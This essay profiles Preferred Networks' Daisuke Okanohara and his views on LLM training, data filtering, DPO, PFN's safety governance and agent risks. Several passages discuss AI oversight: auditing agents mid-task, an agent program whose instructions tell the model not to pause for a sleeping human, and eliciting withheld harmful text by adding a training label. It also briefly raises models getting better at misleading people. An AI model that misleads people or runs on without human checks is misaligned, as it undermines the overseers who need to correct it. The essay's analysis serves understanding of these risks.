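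Unreliable answers, lost jobs and a flood of false information could all threaten a society without causing a catastrophe that kills large numbers of people. Existential risk is narrower still, and means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Okanohara's Kagaku comment mentions neither catastrophe nor existential risk, but readers wouldn't expect an essay on pronouns and grammar to discuss them. Neither this omission nor his warning about experts shows whether he feared or dismissed such risks.

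Okanohara's scientific beliefs do not settle the matter either. He expected, in some form, both that researchers would work out how these models function and that AI would learn as efficiently as a child. The first expectation might make someone worry less about hidden failures, while the second might make them worry more about how capable AI will become. In that comment, he did not draw a conclusion about safety from either.

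In the 2024 exchange, Takigawa said that anyone with a vague sense that AI could solve everything, or a vague dread of it, should allow for how much excited people in business had amplified the mood. This warning against treating the mood as evidence does not address the specific arguments about catastrophe. Okanohara took part in the same debate, but that does not show that he shared Takigawa's view.

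In his slides for a May 2024 trade fair, *生成AIの進化と今後の展望* ("The evolution of generative AI and its prospects"), Okanohara listed himself as a member of the committee working on Japan's AI guidelines for business.

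## Building and governing models from 2024 to 2026

Okanohara had listed the same committee role two months earlier, when he spoke to Japan's language-processing society on 15 March 2024. PFN had released its first LLM, PLaMo-13B, in September 2023. Its next model was to have 100 billion parameters and handle images and speech as well as text. GENIAC, the industry ministry's programme for Japanese generative AI, was supporting the work.

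In his slides, Okanohara promised that PFN would publish the larger model after checking its safety, but he did not name the tests or say what result would stop the release. In his May slides for an education ministry panel, *今後の生成AIに必要な研究開発* ("Research and development needed for future generative AI"), Okanohara (2024) added that PFN would work with academics on the checks.

The five headings of the March talk were training data, architecture, long inputs, inference and multimodal models. Safety was not among them, but according to a note on the slides, he had cut topics for lack of time, so the omission is weak evidence of his priorities.

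Okanohara's warning that well-meant changes to training data can backfire also applies to safety filters. If a developer removes every document that mentions suicide, the model loses the pages that encourage it, but also the advice that crisis lines publish, and may answer a desperate user worse. Okanohara also said that developers cannot easily judge a change to the data by the model's later performance.

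### Judging text with one token

People cannot read trillions of tokens of training text, so Okanohara suggested that LLMs filter and label it. Judging text takes a model much less computation than writing it. To write a 300-token reply, a model has to run about 300 times in sequence, rereading stored results from the text so far each time. To judge the reply, it can process all 300 tokens together and then predict one more, such as "yes" or "no" when asked whether the reply is harmful.

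The probabilities of that one token also provide a score. If the model assigns 0.12 to "yes" and 0.03 to "no", the score for "yes" is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.03), or 80%. A developer can discard documents that score above some limit, or compare two answers and use the result in RLHF or DPO in place of a person's choice. By late May, PFN had a product for this kind of sorting, the PLaMo Preference API. According to Okanohara's trade-fair slides, it is 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary LLM classification.

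In the same slides he argued that a model can prepare data for a model stronger than itself, because recognising is easier than generating. That is plausible, but a model that has learned something false will approve the same mistake in every document, while a large group of human judges would at least make different mistakes. Okanohara told the education ministry panel that people still judged the quality of data but that AI soon would. He wanted research on how to teach AI to do this at scale while keeping the process centred on people, but he did not propose a method. PFN has continued to work on automated judging, and its technical blog lists a July 2026 post by Yasuhiro Fujita on building a Japanese reward model from PLaMo.

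### Direct preference optimization

DPO, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, works RLHF's trade-off backwards. In RLHF, the scores and β determine the best tuned probabilities. Solving that relationship for the score gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + C(x)

The last term, C(x), depends only on the request, so it is the same for both answers. It cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves

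P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−g), where g = β · [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

The LLM's own probabilities now replace the reward model. In the earlier example with a β of 1, tuning raised A from 20% to 40.5% and lowered B from 80% to 59.5%. Then g is ln(2.02) − ln(0.74), or about 1, which matches the difference between the reward model's scores of 2 and 1. DPO reaches these probabilities by adjusting the LLM to make people's recorded choices more probable under the formula.

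DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less computation, but its formula rewards making the preferred answer A more likely relative to the rejected answer B, even if both become less likely. Suppose A starts at 20%, B at 40%, and other answers share the remaining 40%. If training lowers A and B to 10% each, the predicted preference for A rises from 50% to 67%, so the error falls. But the other answers now have 80% of the probability, and nobody has judged them because standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. Like RLHF, DPO also learns what the judges preferred, whether or not it is true.

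### Keeping bad text and labelling it

Okanohara's March slides described an alternative to filtering harmful text out of the training data. Developers can keep the text, label it as bad, and leave the label out when the model generates text. His example was Google's PaLM.

Suppose 5% of the replies to complaints in the training text are abusive. A model that imitates this text will write an abusive reply about 5% of the time. Then suppose a judge labels nine-tenths of the abusive replies and nothing else. Only about 0.5% of the unlabelled replies are abusive, so a model that writes without the label should be abusive about that often. It has still learned what abuse looks like, which helps it recognise abuse from a user.

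The drawback is that the model can still produce the bad text. Anyone who can add the label to the input may be able to elicit it, and a developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot prevent that. In May, Okanohara mentioned the opposite approach, saying that developers who generate their own training data can control it and exclude problem material. He did not say when he would choose each approach. Labelling seems better suited to insults, which a chatbot needs to recognise, and exclusion to instructions for making a weapon.

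### New facts and other minds

In the trade-fair slides, Okanohara also listed three ways a company could give an LLM its private data: fine-tuning (further training on the data), RAG and placing long documents in the prompt. He warned only about fine-tuning, noting reports that hallucination increases when a model learns new facts this way. One likely reason is that fine-tuning rewards the model for stating facts it has not yet learned, which also trains it to make other unsupported statements.

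He also summarised research by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who estimated that LLMs can store two bits of knowledge per parameter, which would be about 3.25 gigabytes for PLaMo-13B. But a model reaches that efficiency only if each fact appears in its training data at least 100 times, and ideally 1,000 times, in varied wording. Okanohara's example of such a fact was the location of PFN's head office in Otemachi, a district of Tokyo. If the same sentence is repeated, the model memorises the sentence and may be unable to use the fact elsewhere. Developers can have an LLM write the variations, although he had cautioned in March that generated text makes existing knowledge easier to learn but does not add new knowledge.

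More training may do less to close the gap he saw in models' understanding of other people's minds. A model with this gap might correctly answer a question about a medicine without noticing that the user has misread the label. A better understanding of what people believe would help, but it would also make a model better at misleading them, a risk Okanohara's slides did not mention.

### Advice to the government

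Okanohara's 2024 slides list the committee on the AI Guidelines for Business, which the industry and communications ministries publish, and a round table between the government and "next-generation leaders" in AI. The slides do not include what he said in either.

Most of his advice to the education ministry panel concerned competitiveness. He wanted researchers to have access to the most advanced computers and models, and more people to move between companies and universities. He also listed research topics for LLMs, including theoretical guarantees of safety, new architectures and better memory.

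Such a guarantee would answer Takigawa's objection that tests cover only a limited number of cases, because a proof can cover every possible input. But it is difficult to state what to prove. "The program never sends a message outside the company network" is precise enough, but "the model never gives harmful advice" is not, because whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next. Okanohara did not specify in his bullet which properties he had in mind.

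He told the panel that AI should support particular tasks and not replace whole jobs. He thought AI could realistically pass the qualifying exams for doctors, lawyers, accountants and several other professionals within three years, but saw a large gap between passing an exam and doing the work. At the trade fair ten days later he was blunter about employment, citing forecasts that AI would automate half of current work and that hundreds of millions of people would change jobs. AI that only supports tasks could still reduce employment, since an employer may need fewer people once each can do the job with half the effort. He did not discuss what should happen to people left worse off.

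### PFN's rules for its own models

PFN did build the 100-billion-parameter model. GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) describes it and the company's next aim, an 8-billion-parameter model that would cost less than a tenth as much to run. It is harder to establish whether PFN kept the promise about safety.

The best evidence is the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), in which Preferred Networks (PFN) answered a questionnaire for AI developers. The report does not present Okanohara's personal opinions. In April 2025, months after the planned release date, PFN wrote that it was "considering" red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, for its LLM products. Elsewhere in the report, it said that it conducts such tests "as necessary". PFN also planned to use BBQ, a test for social bias, and AnswerCarefully, a safety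 dataset.

PFN pointed readers to a paper, a blog post and a download page for PLaMo-100B, but the report does not list which safety tests the model had passed. The company does not disclose test results unless a contract requires it. It said it had experienced no incidents involving advanced AI systems, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts as an incident.

Kenta Oono, who is responsible for AI governance at PFN, explained the company's procedures at a symposium on LLM safety in July 2025. In *Preferred NetworksのAIガバナンスへの取り組み* ("AI governance at Preferred Networks"), Oono (2025) describes a risk and compliance committee that oversees AI risks and reports to the board. Each project goes through a risk review, then writes a development policy recording which items in the company's AI quality guidelines it will follow and why. The chief executive chairs the committee, so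 if PFN has kept this arrangement, Okanohara has chaired it since November 2025.

The rules follow an industry guide to the quality of AI products and the AI Guidelines for Business, on whose committee Okanohara sits. They include fairness, privacy, security, false information, criminal misuse and the misuse of expert knowledge. An earlier talk by Oono, *Preferred Networksにおける大規模言語モデル開発と活用でのAI安全性の考え方* (2025) ("PFN's approach to AI safety in developing and using LLMs"), was for a symposium on quality management, and its agenda included quality control in older machine-learning services. PFN seems to treat AI safety largely as a branch of product quality. This approach suits a system with a defined job and a customer who can say what counts as failure, but it is less suited to a general-purpose model because nobody can list its uses in advance.

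### The risks Okanohara saw in 2026

Okanohara gave a fuller account of AI's dangers on 24 April 2026, in a talk at the finance ministry's research institute. In *生成AIの進化と未来* ("The evolution and future of generative AI"), Okanohara (2026) headed one slide "The year AI's risks surfaced". He listed complaints about the data that companies train on, AI vendors reading users' conversations, and bias in models from other countries, "not only China". He also listed the military use of generative AI and the danger of leaving decisions to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He illustrated the last danger with the Iran war but did not specify on the slide which decisions he meant.

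Agents had become much more capable since his book. He reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 12 hours, and that the length of tasks that models could manage was doubling every four months. He also showed AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an LLM runs experiments to improve the training of LLMs. Its instructions tell the model not to ask whether to continue, because the human may be asleep.

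Later in the talk, however, Okanohara recommended that people at work divide a large job into tasks, decide what data an agent may see and what it may do, and audit the agent as it works so that they can intervene. He called OpenClaw, a popular agent program, convenient but very dangerous, because an AI with access to both confidential and public information uses them alike.

A simple calculation shows how much auditing during a task can help. Assume an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and is equally likely to fail in each hour. A reviewer catches 90% of failures and never rejects good work, and the agent redoes whatever the reviewer rejects.

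| When the reviewer checks | Accepted results that are sound | Average hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 12 |
| Once, at the end | 91% | 22 |
| After every hour | 93% | 13 |

Frequent checks barely improve the final result here, but they avoid a lot of repeated work. They matter more if an agent can do lasting damage before it finishes, for example by deleting a customer's records. But they take up a reviewer's time, and AutoResearch is attractive because it can run while people sleep.

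### Dependence on foreign models

Okanohara spent much of the April talk arguing for Japanese AI. He warned that a cloud provider could analyse its users' requests, and that governments could use access to AI as a bargaining chip. He cited the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model publicly because of its cybersecurity capabilities. He expected developers to withhold many future models too.

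He also concluded that Japan had to keep building its own models to keep its expertise and secure its supply. He heads a company that sells such models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. He acknowledged that foreign systems are affordable for what they do, that several good ones are free to download, and that a competitive model can cost hundreds of billions of yen with no guarantee of success. His argument about expertise is stronger than his argument about supply. A foreign model running on a Japanese company's own machines would also keep the company's data private and could not easily be cut off, but it would not give Japan the ability to build a replacement.

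In his slides, Okanohara also called for AI without bias towards any state or ideology, and for AI that protects Japanese social norms. These aims can conflict because people in Japan disagree about many norms, such as whether married couples should have to share a surname. A developer who trains a model to favour one answer introduces a bias, even if most users approve. Okanohara did not explain how PFN would decide which norms to protect.

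### The agreement with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries

In an interview that Gakusei Shinbun published in November 2026, Okanohara said he wanted AI to become social infrastructure, like electricity and water. PFN had moved in that direction on 31 August, when it signed the agreement for Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' 10-billion-yen investment, subject to approval by PFN's shareholders. The two companies plan to develop AI for machines and systems in infrastructure and national security.

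The unsigned part of Preferred Networks' announcement calls for understanding and control, and says developers must also combine the AI safely with existing equipment. In his comment, Okanohara called the task difficult by world standards. He wrote that better model performance would not be enough without reliability, speed and an understanding of each site's constraints.

Those are demanding engineering goals, but a system can meet them and still do the wrong thing. For example, a controller that is never offline and responds within a millisecond may misclassify an unusual situation and close the wrong valve. Preventing that requires the understanding and control mentioned in the unsigned text, or limits on what the controller can do without a person's approval.

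Okanohara had listed the military use of generative AI as a risk four months before the agreement. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries makes defence equipment, but the announcement does not say whether the joint work will include weapons or which decisions people will still make.
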